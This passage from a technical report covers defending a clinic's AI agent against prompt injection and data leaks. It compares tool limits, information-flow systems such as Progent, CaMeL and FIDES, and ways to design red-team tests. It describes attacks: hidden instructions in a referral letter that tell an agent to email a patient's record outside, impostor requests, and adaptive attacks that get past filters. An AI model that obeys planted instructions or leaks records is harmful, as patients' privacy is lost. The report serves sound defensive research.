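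In a test on 120 scenarios, a filter for messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. The filter relied on a list of every sensitive field and a list of the fields each task required. Few operators would have these lists, so most would have to write them. With such lists, it would often be simpler to give the agent only the three fields it needs and leave the other 26 in the database.

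### Leaks that an attacker can read

Huang and colleagues count only the private data an attacker can recover from text he can see. Their method, CIPL, follows private data from where the agent stores it to where it becomes visible. They tested four agents: two with a memory of past records, one that answers from retrieved documents, and one that calls a tool. They ran 30 attack queries against each agent, five times on each of five models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-plus.

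| Source or route of the leak | Attacks that recovered something | Attacks that recovered everything the agent had retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the models. The memory agents leaked everything in every repetition on every model, which suggests that their design mattered more than the model. The document and tool agents were small test systems with only five private items each, so the rates don't apply to a clinic.

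When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for private data from the prompts for the tool agent, the leak rate fell to between 0% and 6.7%, but in AgentLeak, attacks made almost no difference. The two studies measure different things. An agent may pass unneeded data to another agent in ordinary work without showing any of it to the user, and an attacker still has to get that data into text they can read.

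At the clinic, replies, outgoing emails and requests to outside tools need checks first because they can reach an attacker directly. How urgently internal messages and logs need checks depends on who can read them. A detector on any other route would miss the same things as a detector on the reply, which is one reason to block some data by rule before the tool runs.

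## What do limits on tools and data flow add?

With limits on tools and data flow, the operator decides in advance which actions the agent may take and where data may go. Unlike a filter, these limits don't have to recognise an attack or a piece of personal data in a text, so the same rules apply even when an attack uses entirely new wording.

A single case can show how they differ. A receptionist asks the clinic's agent to read a new referral letter for Ana Ruiz and email a summary to Ana's doctor, Dr Patel. Someone has hidden an instruction in the letter to email Ana's full record to an outside address. Row-level security doesn't help, because the receptionist is allowed to read the record. Suppose the input filter has also failed to catch the instruction.

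### Tools, arguments and recipients

The simplest limit is an allow-list of tools. An agent that only looks up appointments needs no email function, and without one it can't carry out the hidden instruction. The receptionist's agent does need email, so the operator has to restrict how it uses the tool. Before the software runs a call, an argument check inspects the details the model filled in. A rule that every address must end in the clinic's domain would reject the outside address.

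*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that if an agent's sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. Restricting recipients to the clinic's domain reduces that risk, but an attacker with a mailbox at the clinic can still receive the record.

With a fixed recipient, the software looks up Ana's doctor in the clinic's directory, and the model writes only the message. The hidden instruction can no longer redirect the email, though it can still affect the content. Two of the three kinds of attack that worked in AgentRedBench, adding a link and changing a message's content, need no new recipient. A link's web address could contain Ana's diagnosis, and Dr Patel would send the diagnosis to the attacker by clicking the link.

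*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design, the action-selector pattern. As in centron's tutorial, the model only picks a predefined action and fills in the details, but here it never reads the result, so text planted in the database can't influence it. This pattern suits appointment lookups but rules out summarising a letter.

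### Permissions for a single task

Fixed rules have to allow for every task the agent might receive, so they are looser than any one task requires. If the receptionist sometimes writes to insurers, the operator can't ban all outside addresses. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that writes rules for each task. A language model reads the user's request and proposes a list of permitted calls, which for the receptionist's request might be:

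```
allow read_letter if patient_id = 4711
allow send_email  if to = "patel@clinic.example"
```

Ordinary software checks every tool call against the list of rules and blocks any that matches none. The email to the outside address fails, and the agent receives an error message but can carry on with the summary.

Many tasks turn out to need further steps along the way, so the model proposes a revised list after each tool result. This exposes the list to attack, because the model that revises it also reads the letter. Progent therefore checks each revision with a solver, a program that uses logic to determine whether the new list permits any call that the old one did not. The software applies a revision automatically if it only removes permissions, and requires approval if it adds any. A revision that drops one permission and adds another has to count as an addition, or an attacker could exchange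 a harmless permission for a harmful one. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

They tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a similar benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the rules.

| Test | Agent's model | Approval of new permissions | ASR without defence | ASR with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Automatic | 39.9% | 1.0% |
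| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | By a person | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | Automatic | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | Automatic | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. They used automatic approval to represent the worst case, a user who accepts everything. The guarantee restricts only unapproved changes, so it gave no protection in those runs. The 1.0% therefore mainly measures how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the lists, against attacks that predate Progent. The researchers also report that Progent still substantially reduced the ASR in a separate adaptive attack that exploited users' mistakes.

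Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that included this information reduced the attack success rate to zero.

Progent also doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes. The letter could still make the agent leave an allergy out of the summary, and the email to Dr Patel would match the rule.

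### Approval by a person

If the software shows the receptionist each email before sending it, she will probably notice the outside address and refuse approval. Approval works best when harmful actions look wrong and requests are rare.

On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's revisions needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a low burden. But a task can involve many revisions. If a task had ten, and each independently had a 6% chance of needing approval, the chance of at least one interruption would be

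`1 − 0.94¹⁰ = 0.46`

or 46%. A receptionist who handles a hundred such tasks a day would soon approve by habit.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even careful reviewers can miss data hidden in non-printing characters. Reviewing a draft is much harder by voice than on a screen. They consider it impractical for an agent that queries databases to request approval for every transfer, because the number of requests grows with the number of user questions, retries and queries. An operator can keep approvals rare by requiring them only for unusual actions, such as an email to an address the clinic has never used.

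User approval also works only if the user is honest. An employee who wants a colleague's test results will approve her own request, so someone else has to review it or the database has to block it.

### One model to read, another to plan

The hidden instruction is dangerous because the same model reads the letter and decides what to do next. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its steps before it reads any outside text. For the receptionist, the steps are to read the letter and email a summary to Dr Patel. The instruction can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can still influence the summary.

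The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, such as a letter, and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's summary under a name such as `$SUMMARY`, and the privileged model can tell the email tool to send `$SUMMARY` without reading its contents.

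This separation fails if an important detail of the action comes from the untrusted text. Suppose the receptionist wants the summary sent to the referring doctor, whose address is in the letter. The plan is correct, but the attacker can make the quarantined model return a different address.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by tracking each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program for this request would be:

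```python
letter  = read_letter(patient_id=4711)
address = ask_reader("Find the referring doctor's email", letter)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this letter", letter)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks those records and allows or denies the call. The clinic's policy could deny this email because the address came from the letter, or because the attacker is not allowed to read the summary.

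The first of those rules would also stop the email if the letter were genuine. To avoid that, the clinic could have the program look up the referring doctor in a trusted directory. Neither rule would stop the letter from distorting the summary, since the quarantined model can still be manipulated.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove, before a program runs, how information will move through it. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and affects how well it completes tasks.

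### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that also attaches labels to data. One label records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result:

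`readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)`

If Dr Patel, Ana and the receptionist may read the letter, and Dr Patel, the receptionist and the billing office may read an invoice, then only Dr Patel and the receptionist may read a text that draws on both.

The software applies two rules before a tool call. It permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action. It permits a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. The second rule blocks a message to the outside address, regardless of how the attacker got the model to attempt it.

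The first rule would severely limit an ordinary agent, because once the letter enters the context window, everything the model then writes counts as untrusted, including the legitimate email to Dr Patel. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in named variables outside the planning model's context, as in the dual LLM pattern. It hides only the data that would change the context's label, so the model can still read the rest.

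The planner sometimes needs a fact from the hidden text, such as whether the letter asks for an appointment. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering yes or no. A policy may then let that answer affect the plan, because one bit is too little to hold an instruction. Many such answers together could still leak data. Thirty can distinguish just over a billion possibilities, enough to convey a nine-digit Social Security number, so an operator who lets such answers out should limit their number.

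Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no feature. The table shows how many attacks they judged successful after inspecting the results, and the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
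| Ordinary agent with the rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In tests by Costa and colleagues, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same rules. They highlight this difference of 8 percentage points, but an ordinary agent without rules completed 84%. An operator who has no data flow rules today would therefore lose about two-fifths of the completed tasks by switching to FIDES with this model. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with rules doubled to 16 percentage points.

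Most of the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o were ones it was meant to block. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The clinic's equivalent would be a request to make the arrangements described in the referral letter. Delegating this would be useful, but the letter's legitimate instructions and the planted one have the same label.

The absence of successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a clinic doesn't know which fields attackers will use. If it labelled letters as untrusted but trusted a "preferred name" field that patients fill in themselves, an instruction in that field would influence the planner.

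FIDES also does not track what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent books an appointment at the diabetes clinic because of something in the letter, anyone who sees the booking learns the diagnosis, even though no labelled text reached them. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would require banning almost every visible action once the agent has read confidential data.

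The rules also don't prevent a model's own mistakes. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw a transaction for a large amount and changed the password without opening the transaction's hidden description. The rules allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

### Patterns and rules for databases

For agents that write their own SQL, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the model write both the query and the code that analyses the result, without reading any rows. Text that an attacker plants in a table then never reaches the model, but the model also can't notice that a query returned the wrong data and try again. The analysis code still needs a sandbox, because a user's message can make the model write harmful code.

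The map-reduce pattern suits questions about many records, such as which of this week's 200 referral letters are urgent. A separate model instance reads each letter and can answer only yes or no, and ordinary code collects the answers. Malicious instructions in one letter can get that letter marked as urgent, but they can't affect how the software treats the other 199.

Context minimisation deals with attacks typed by the user. The model turns the user's message into a query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query's result. An impostor's story can't influence the wording of the reply, but it has already influenced the query, so the database still has to check whose records the user may see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving a booking assistant the same calendar access as its user. They also suggest withholding event descriptions from the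 assistant while it looks for free slots, because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose data flow rules that the database itself enforces. Unlike a row-level policy, a data flow policy can take into account how a query combines rows into a result. Their prototype, FlowGuard, rewrites each query so that the database checks the policy as it runs. Adapted to the clinic's letters, their policy against prompt injection would be:

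```
POLICY OVER letters
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The database drops any result that draws on a letter not yet marked as sanitised. In the receptionist's case, the agent's query returns nothing, so the model never reads the hidden instruction. It also can't write the summary until the letter is marked as sanitised. Summers and colleagues mention validation by a user or a pattern check. A pattern check would miss what other pattern filters miss, and if staff have to read every letter first, the agent saves little work.

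Another of their policies drops any result based on fewer than three people when a member of the public runs the query. Like the minimum group size in the earlier salary example, it can't stop someone from working out one person's figure by subtracting one result from another. To prevent that, the database would have to track several queries together. Summers and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with following data into other tools. They measured only FlowGuard's speed and ran no attacks against it. On a standard set of database queries, it added almost no delay in most cases.

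### The Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check for a whole design. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

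The receptionist's agent has all three. The clinic could accept letters only from senders it trusts, fix the recipient of the agent's emails, or require approval for each email. Taking away access to private data would leave the agent with nothing to summarise. Which of the three an agent has can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

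The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers actions that change state. This matters for cases like ServiceNow's, where the agent leaked a ticket by writing its text into another ticket. Willison (2025) welcomes the addition in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta covers only data theft. He calls the rule the best practical advice while there is no reliable defence against prompt injection.

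Willison later objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state "safe". Such an agent can cause harm even without private data, but an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple. Meta has since changed the label. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta also says that some tasks will be hard to fit to the rule, such as background processes in which a request for approval would be disruptive.

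Like the trifecta, the rule doesn't cover personal data that the agent reveals in an ordinary reply, so a clinic that follows it still has to verify who is asking.

### Use in 2026

Recent guidance for companies focuses on the simpler controls. Meta said it prefers to satisfy the Rule of Two with ordinary software guardrails and human approval, and treated supervision by other AI systems as a subject for research. OpenAI's August guide, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it may do there. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

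The evidence for the stricter systems still comes from benchmarks and prototypes. Microsoft has published FIDES's code with a tutorial. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two common toolkits for building agents, with only a few lines of code. In AgentDojo's simulated tasks, attacks on these setups succeeded about 1% of the time. The tests show that Progent works with real toolkits, but not how it would perform with a clinic's staff and records.

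Operators would also have to write and maintain the rules. FIDES needs labels on every source of data, and FlowGuard needs policies on the tables. Summers and colleagues expect that administrators could have hundreds or thousands of data flow policies, and how to combine them safely is still an open question.

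## How is a red-team test designed?

Testers who only want to find a weakness can try anything and stop at the first leak. Measuring how much a guardrail helps takes more planning, because the result also depends on who attacks, what they want, what they know and how many attempts they get. A change in any of these can be mistaken for an effect of the guardrail.

### Who attacks, and for what

The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend. The clinic has at least four kinds of attacker to consider.

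| Attacker | Controls | Sees | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a login | Messages to the public chat | The agent's replies | Learn Ben Cole's next appointment by posing as Ben |
| Ordinary user | Messages under her own login | Replies to her | Read another patient's diagnosis |
| Insider | Messages under a staff login | Replies, and the records her job requires | Read a colleague's test results |
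| Author of a document | Text in a letter or booking note | Only what the agent sends out | Receive Ana's full record by email |

Which layer looks useful in a test can depend on who the attacker is. Row-level security stops a patient who asks for someone else's row, but it doesn't stop an attacker who writes a letter that a receptionist opens. Fixing the email recipient prevents the letter writer from receiving the record, but it doesn't stop a patient who reads the answer in the chat.

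Many public benchmarks cover only the last row of the table. AutoDojo and AgentRedBench, for example, both assume an honest user. A good score on them is no evidence of how well the guardrails handle impostors or curious staff, so an operator has to write tests for those cases itself.

Each attack goal has to be specific enough to check. "Leak patient data" is too vague, but testers can check whether "the diagnosis of patient 4712 appears in a reply to patient 4711". Using invented patients with unique details makes the check easier and keeps a successful attack from harming anyone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark with an open competition, uses only synthetic secrets, and six of its 21 scenarios concern leaks of personal or other data.

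The goals should also vary in difficulty. In a baseline run of that benchmark, with 50 contests per scenario, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three with no successes. A guardrail can't show a benefit on goals where attacks already always fail, and the average success rate across a mixed set depends heavily on how many easy goals it contains.

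### Where the attack enters

Some tests, including the 2025 contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), cover both direct and indirect attacks. An operator should report the results for each separately, because a filter on the user's messages does not check text that an attacker has planted in a letter.

The success of an indirect attack also depends on what the honest user asks the agent to do. *AutoDojo* sorts requests by how much they leave the agent's actions to the content it reads. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to that content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The rates for the two more precise kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. The clinic should therefore test both "make the arrangements in this letter" and "summarise this letter"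 if its staff make both requests.

### Who writes the attacks

Human testers write inventive attacks, but slowly. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven expert testers spent 144 hours and about $20,000 on 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. Each success cost roughly $52. The exercises listed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) drew variously on security experts, subject specialists and the general public. A clinic would benefit from including a receptionist, who knows which requests sound routine.

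Using a template takes much less work. Testers write one attack text with a blank for the goal and reuse it in every test. The results are easy to repeat, but they only show how the system handles that one wording.

A language model can write a new attack for each goal and revise it after a failure. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker typically needed two to five rounds to succeed against agents that handle customer records.

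Automated tools can generate many attacks without covering many techniques, so a test report should count distinct techniques as well as attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two attack tools on the same small model, then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, with attackers hijacking up to 47.5% of tasks (19 of 40), compared with 27.5% (11 of 40) for the other. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute it at least partly to tools that reword one successful trick over and over.

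Some attacks take several turns, and a test that sends only single messages would miss them. For example, a patient might ask a series of questions that each seem harmless but together reveal who is in treatment. Someone who attacks through a letter usually gets only one turn with the same reader, although they can send another letter.

### How many attempts, and with what knowledge

An attacker who fails can often try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

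`1 − (1 − p)ᵏ`

With *p* at 0.5%, this gives 7% for 15 attempts, 39% for 100 and 92% for 500. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and some goals may be impossible to reach. Dingeto and Leeney tried to separate the effect of repeating an attack from the effect of revising it. Repeated attempts raised the attack success rate by 13.6 percentage points, and revising the attack between attempts added another 8.3, though with 96 scenarios the second gain could be due to chance.

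A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. In the security company Gray Swan's public tracker of AI risks, attacks on the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for the worst, an open model from Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The clinic can give each simulated attacker about as many attempts as a real one would have. It can lock a patient's account after several suspicious messages, but it can't easily stop an outsider from sending many letters.

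Testers also have to decide what the attacker knows. An attacker may have access to the model's full internals, only the scores it computes, or only its replies. Someone attacking a clinic's system usually sees only the replies. The attacker may also know which guardrails are in place, and security engineers traditionally assume so because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone reveals how it works.

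### AgentDojo as a test environment

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which several earlier results in this report rely on, simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker's goals, called injection tasks. The software places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in an email, then gives the agent a user task to complete with simulated tools. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the environment to see whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

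Every user task meets every injection task in the same environment. The first version therefore had

`40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629`

test cases, for the workspace, Slack, travel and banking in that order. The same user tasks also run without an attack, which shows how much ordinary work a defence prevents.

The 2024 results are now dated. Every model then solved less than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. The strongest single attack text succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the user and the model by their correct names. Leaving the names out lowered the rate by about two percentage points, but getting either name wrong lowered it to about 23%. Limiting the agent to tools chosen before it read any outside data reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. That limit could not have worked in 17% of the cases, because the tools required for the user's task were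 enough to carry out the attack. A clinic's test needs such cases too, or it will overstate how well limits on tools work.

Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1, with all of the growth in workspace cases, which rose from 240 to 560. Some of the new cases come from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government adaptation that added attacks aimed at mass data theft, the kind most relevant to a clinic.

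The standard attack, however, is outdated. *AutoDojo* reports that it succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so almost any guardrail tested on that model would appear nearly perfect. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, criticises AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for using template attacks and simple tasks, which create a false sense of security. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, and two of the group did so themselves with David Hofer in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The simulated offices and banks remain useful, but a low success rate for the built-in attack is weak evidence of security.

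### Static and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence under test. If a filter blocks a planted letter, an adaptive attacker rewrites it and tries again, while a static test records the attack as failed and moves on.

*AutoDojo* used AgentDojo's tasks to test an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. A language model wrote and revised prompt injections for six rounds per target, and the only feedback it received was how often each one had worked.

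| Defence | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (limits on actions, plus a model that looks for injections) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Progent, the system that writes tool rules for each task, held the success rate of adaptive attacks to 7.7%. PIGuard is the best defence in the table against static attacks but the second worst against adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks ran for only six rounds, so a more patient attacker might do better against all of these defences.

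In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) allowed attackers far more effort. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The Meta SecAlign paper, for example, had reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, and in the team's own static test, as few as 1% of attacks succeeded against two other defences.

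| What the defence relies on | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | ASR above 95% |
| Wording of the prompt | RPO | ASR 96–98% |
| Training of the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | ASR 100% |
| Training of the model | Meta SecAlign | ASR 96% |
| A separate filter | ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | ASR above 90% |
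| A separate filter | PIGuard | ASR 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | ASR 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences. They also don't predict how often attacks on the clinic would succeed, because the attackers had ample computing power and, against the filters, saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt. The results do show that attackers can succeed more often than a low static rate suggests. All 12 defences depend on a model reading text correctly. The study didn't test database permissions or rules about where data may go, so it gives no reason to doubt those.

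Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. Newer automated attackers may now do better than people. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI trained for such attacks broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios. People succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI made the comparison itself, and neither article gives the number of attempts on each side. OpenAI keeps the model internal, so the clinic can't use it.

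### Public competitions

A public competition brings in many adaptive attackers at once. Gray Swan held a large one on agents, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in late 2025 with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final reply.

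Participants found at least one successful attack on every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although Claude's rate was the lowest, participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

The contest gave attackers unusual help. They could read the whole conversation their text would be inserted into, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. But they had only one turn, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the totals, so the rates don't reflect equal effort on every scenario.

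CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, says such contests matter because models increasingly resist known static attacks. Gray Swan has repeated this contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bug bounty against agents in the form companies deploy.

*APort Vault* (2026) used a smaller contest, held from March to August 2026, to test a single layer. Participants tried to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money to recipients its policy did not allow. They made 4,371 usable attempts over 1,128 sessions, and nobody got an unpermitted payment through the strictest configuration. The researchers then replayed the same attacks with the authorisation layer removed. If a payment goes through only in the replay, the layer probably prevented it. The comparison may understate the layer's value, because people wrote the attacks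 with the layer in place and might have found easier ones without it.

### Eight versions to credit three layers

The clinic has three layers to compare: database rules, filters, and limits on tools and data flow. Enkrypt AI added its controls to the scheduler in one fixed order, and several at once, so nobody can tell which of them did the work. If the clinic switches each layer on and off independently, it gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. With 60 goals, 15 for each kind of attacker, and three repeats, the test takes

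`8 × 60 × 3 = 1,440`

runs, or 180 per version. The repeats are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had broken, many failed.

The counts below are invented to show the calculation.

| Database rules | Filters | Tool and flow limits | Successes in 180 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 120 |
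| On | Off | Off | 60 |
| Off | On | Off | 50 |
| Off | Off | On | 70 |
| On | On | Off | 25 |
| On | Off | On | 30 |
| Off | On | On | 28 |
| On | On | On | 13 |

Four pairs of versions differ only in the database rules. Switching the rules on prevents 60 successful attacks when no other layer is on, 25 when the filters are on, 40 when the tool limits are on, and 15 when both are on. The average reduction is 35 successful attacks, or 19 percentage points. An operator would therefore measure a reduction of 60 if the database rules were added first, but 15 if they were added last. Both figures are correct, but 15 is more useful to a clinic that already has the other layers and wants to know whether the database rules are worth adding. Testing the input and output filters separately would require 16 versions and 2,880 runs.

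Replaying the same attack texts against all eight versions makes the results directly comparable, but it is a static test. In an adaptive test, the attacker needs the same limit on attempts against each version, and a limit of five per run would mean up to 7,200 attempts. A smaller plan is to run the static test on all eight versions and the adaptive test on four: the full version and the three that each lack one layer.

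Measuring the false block rate requires separate runs with legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. To match the impostor who asks for Ben's appointment, the real Ben sends the same words from his own login. To match the referral letter with a hidden instruction, another letter properly asks the clinic to send a report to a specialist. Sixty such requests, run three times on each version, add another 1,440 runs. They would expose a filter that blocks a tenth of ordinary work, but 60 distinct requests are too few to detect a false block rate of 1%. A larger sample of everyday requests, run on the full version alone to limit the number of runs, can detect rates that low.

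### What to hold fixed and what to log

The versions must differ only in their layers and use the same model release, model settings, system prompt and data. The software should restore the database before every run, or a record the agent changed in one run will affect the next. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which compared 13 models on AgentDojo, set the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's replies) to zero throughout and scored all the saved logs by the same procedure.

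Small differences between test setups are easy to introduce. In SecOPD's evaluation, the new defence ran with a maximum context of 32,768 tokens, while the undefended model and an older defence had 16,384. This may not have affected the results, but the published comparison can't rule it out. Even a tool's name can change the results. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when a harmless tool in AgentDojo was renamed with more threatening wording, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 5.4 percentage points where the task needed that tool and rose by 5.2 where it didn't. If a guardrail limits tools and also rewrites their descriptions, a test would mix the effects of the two changes.

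The log should record, for every run:

- the version, the goal, the attack text and the number of the attempt
- the login, and the identity that the software passed to the database
- each query and the rows it returned
- each tool call with its details, including calls that a rule blocked
- each filter's score as well as its verdict
- everything the agent sent out, by any route

With the scores, the clinic can later work out what a different threshold would have flagged. The rows and calls show how far an attack got before something stopped it. If the database returned only Ana's own row in a run, the filters had nothing to catch, and the run is not evidence that they work.

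## When does an attack count as a success?

The judge in a red-team test is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judges with different criteria can produce very different attack success rates from the same log. To interpret a published rate, a reader needs to know what counted as a success, what the rate is a percentage of, and how often the judge was wrong.

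### From compliance to disclosure

The receptionist asks for a summary of the referral letter, which contains a hidden instruction to email out Ana Ruiz's full record. A tester could count any of these events as a successful attack.

| Event | What the log shows | What could still prevent disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not refuse | A reply without a refusal | The reply may contain only the summary |
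| It followed the instruction | A plan to send the full record | The agent may give up or make a mistake |
| It called a forbidden tool | A call to the full-record lookup, which the summary does not need | A tool rule or the database may reject the call |
| It retrieved protected data | The rows of Ana's record | A recipient rule or an output filter may stop the email |
| The data reached the attacker | A delivered email with the record in it | Nothing |

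Only the last of these events is disclosure, and it can happen without some of the others. An impostor who asks for Ben Cole's next appointment gets it through the ordinary lookup tool. A test that counts forbidden tool calls would miss this attack, even though the attacker has the data.

More often, the earlier events overstate disclosure. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker achieved their goal in only 17.1%. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites a similar gap in an earlier benchmark, WASP, where attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. Some agents abandon the attack partway, and others aren't capable enough to finish it, as Debenedetti and colleagues found with weaker models on AgentDojo. A low success rate may therefore rise when the operator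 switches to a more capable model.

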